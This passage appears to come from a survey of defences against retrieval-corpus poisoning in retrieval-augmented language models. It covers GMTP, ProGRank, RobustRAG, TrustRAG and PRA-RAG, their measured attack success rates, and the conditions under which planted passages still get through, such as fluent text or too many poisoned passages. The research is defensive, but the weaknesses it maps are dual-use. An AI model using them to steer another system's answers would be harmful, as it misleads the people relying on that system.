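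With DPR as the retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of planted passages in all three attacks, including the fluent ones that the perplexity filter often missed. BERT gave the suspicious tokens in planted passages an average probability of at most 0.06%, compared with 14% to 34% in relevant documents. A perplexity filter averages over the whole passage, so ordinary sentences can hide a few strange words. GMTP avoids this by checking only the influential words.

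GMTP also discards useful passages that contain rare but important words, such as names. In two of the three test setups, nDCG@10 without an attack fell from 0.418 to 0.389 on Natural Questions and by a third, from 0.171 to 0.114, on MS MARCO. In the remaining setup, the Natural Questions score rose to 0.478. Kim and colleagues report these no-attack scores separately for each attack, but the scores should not depend on which attack comes later, so it is uncertain how much GMTP reduces search quality. They did not test false documents written in ordinary language, and they expect GMTP to struggle with them.

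*ProGRank* describes a related method that needs no second model. It makes small random changes to each passage or to the encoder's internal calculations, then measures how consistently the gradient of the similarity score points in one direction. If g₁ to g_R are the gradients from R such runs, the consistency is approximately

$$\frac{\big\lVert\frac1R\sum_r g_r\big\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

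The consistency measure is 1 for two identical gradients and 0.71 for two of equal length at right angles. The system lowers the scores of inconsistent passages, on the theory that optimised text depends on a few fragile matches. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, planted passages still reached the top 50 for about 30% of queries. The method reportedly also worked against attacks adapted to it, but the theory gives little reason to expect it to catch a fluent passage that is really about the question.

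### Limiting the harm after retrieval

Robust aggregation is meant to keep planted passages from controlling the answer even when some get through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called RobustRAG, in which the language model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. The system then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and uses only the common keywords to write the final answer.

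If the model reads ten passages separately, one planted passage can change only one of the ten answers. Suppose six answers name Everest as the highest mountain, three say nothing useful, and one names Fuji because of the planted passage. A threshold that drops any name appearing in fewer than three answers removes Fuji. With five planted passages, five answers could name Fuji and at most five would name Everest, so Fuji would pass the threshold.

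For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that their system, RobustRAG, will answer correctly whatever text the planted passage contains. Their main tests allowed one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and 38% were proven to stay correct under attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack, but none of its answers had such a proof.

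A basic limit is that useful legitimate passages must outnumber malicious ones. Many questions don't meet this condition even when only one passage is planted. Most SciFact claims, for example, have only one relevant document in the collection.

Kim and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten retrieved passages and five planted passages per query, far more than its guarantee covers. The attacker's answer appeared for 54% of queries on Natural Questions, 86% on HotpotQA and 46% on MS MARCO, compared with 80%, 89.5% and 72.5% without a defence. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also reports success rates above 50% in most scenarios for attacks on RobustRAG and another defence, InstructRAG. TrustRAG, which also draws on what the language model already knows, usually stopped the attacks, but its accuracy was often more than 20% below that of an ordinary system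 without an attack.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aggregates embeddings to avoid running the language model many times. The system retrieves K passages and forms every subset of n passages. It joins the embeddings in each subset end to end into a single point, and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of these points. It then passes on a weighted average of the embeddings in the central subset.

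The method needs a majority of subsets to contain no planted passage. If ε of the K passages are planted, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten passages (K = 10) form 45 pairs (n = 2), and at least 23 of those pairs must be clean. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs and three leave only 21, so the method tolerates two. With subsets of three, it tolerates only one.

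If the condition holds, the planted passages can turn the central point by an angle of at most 2R, where R is the radius of a ball around the original central point that still contains most subsets after any allowed change. The faster approximation that Tan and colleagues use in practice has a limit of three times its estimated radius. On MS MARCO, they report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% when two in ten retrieved passages are poisoned, the most that the method can tolerate when it uses pairs.

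This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far the centre can move in the embedding space, not errors in the answer. A true sentence and a false one about France's capital can have nearly the same embedding, so replacing one with the other may hardly move the centre. Tan and colleagues write that their certificate does not require clean and planted passages to be far apart, but they later use such an assumption to ensure the central subset is clean.

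Both methods depend on the retriever to return few planted passages. The attack success rate at k doesn't measure that number, because it is the same whether the top ten contains one planted passage or five. When Sung and colleagues planted five passages per SciFact query, the combined search returned an average of 5.00 of them in its top ten, more than PRA-RAG can tolerate with pairs. The average on NFCorpus was 4.22.

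A second encoder could help keep the number of planted passages within the limit. Suppose an attacker plants five passages, each with an independent 80% chance of getting past one encoder. The chance that three or more get through is 94%. If a second encoder reduces each passage's chance to 4%, as in the earlier example, the chance that three or more get through falls to 0.06%. But if the five passages are near-copies that get through or fail together, it is 4%. If the attacker has optimised them against both encoders, it could be 60%.
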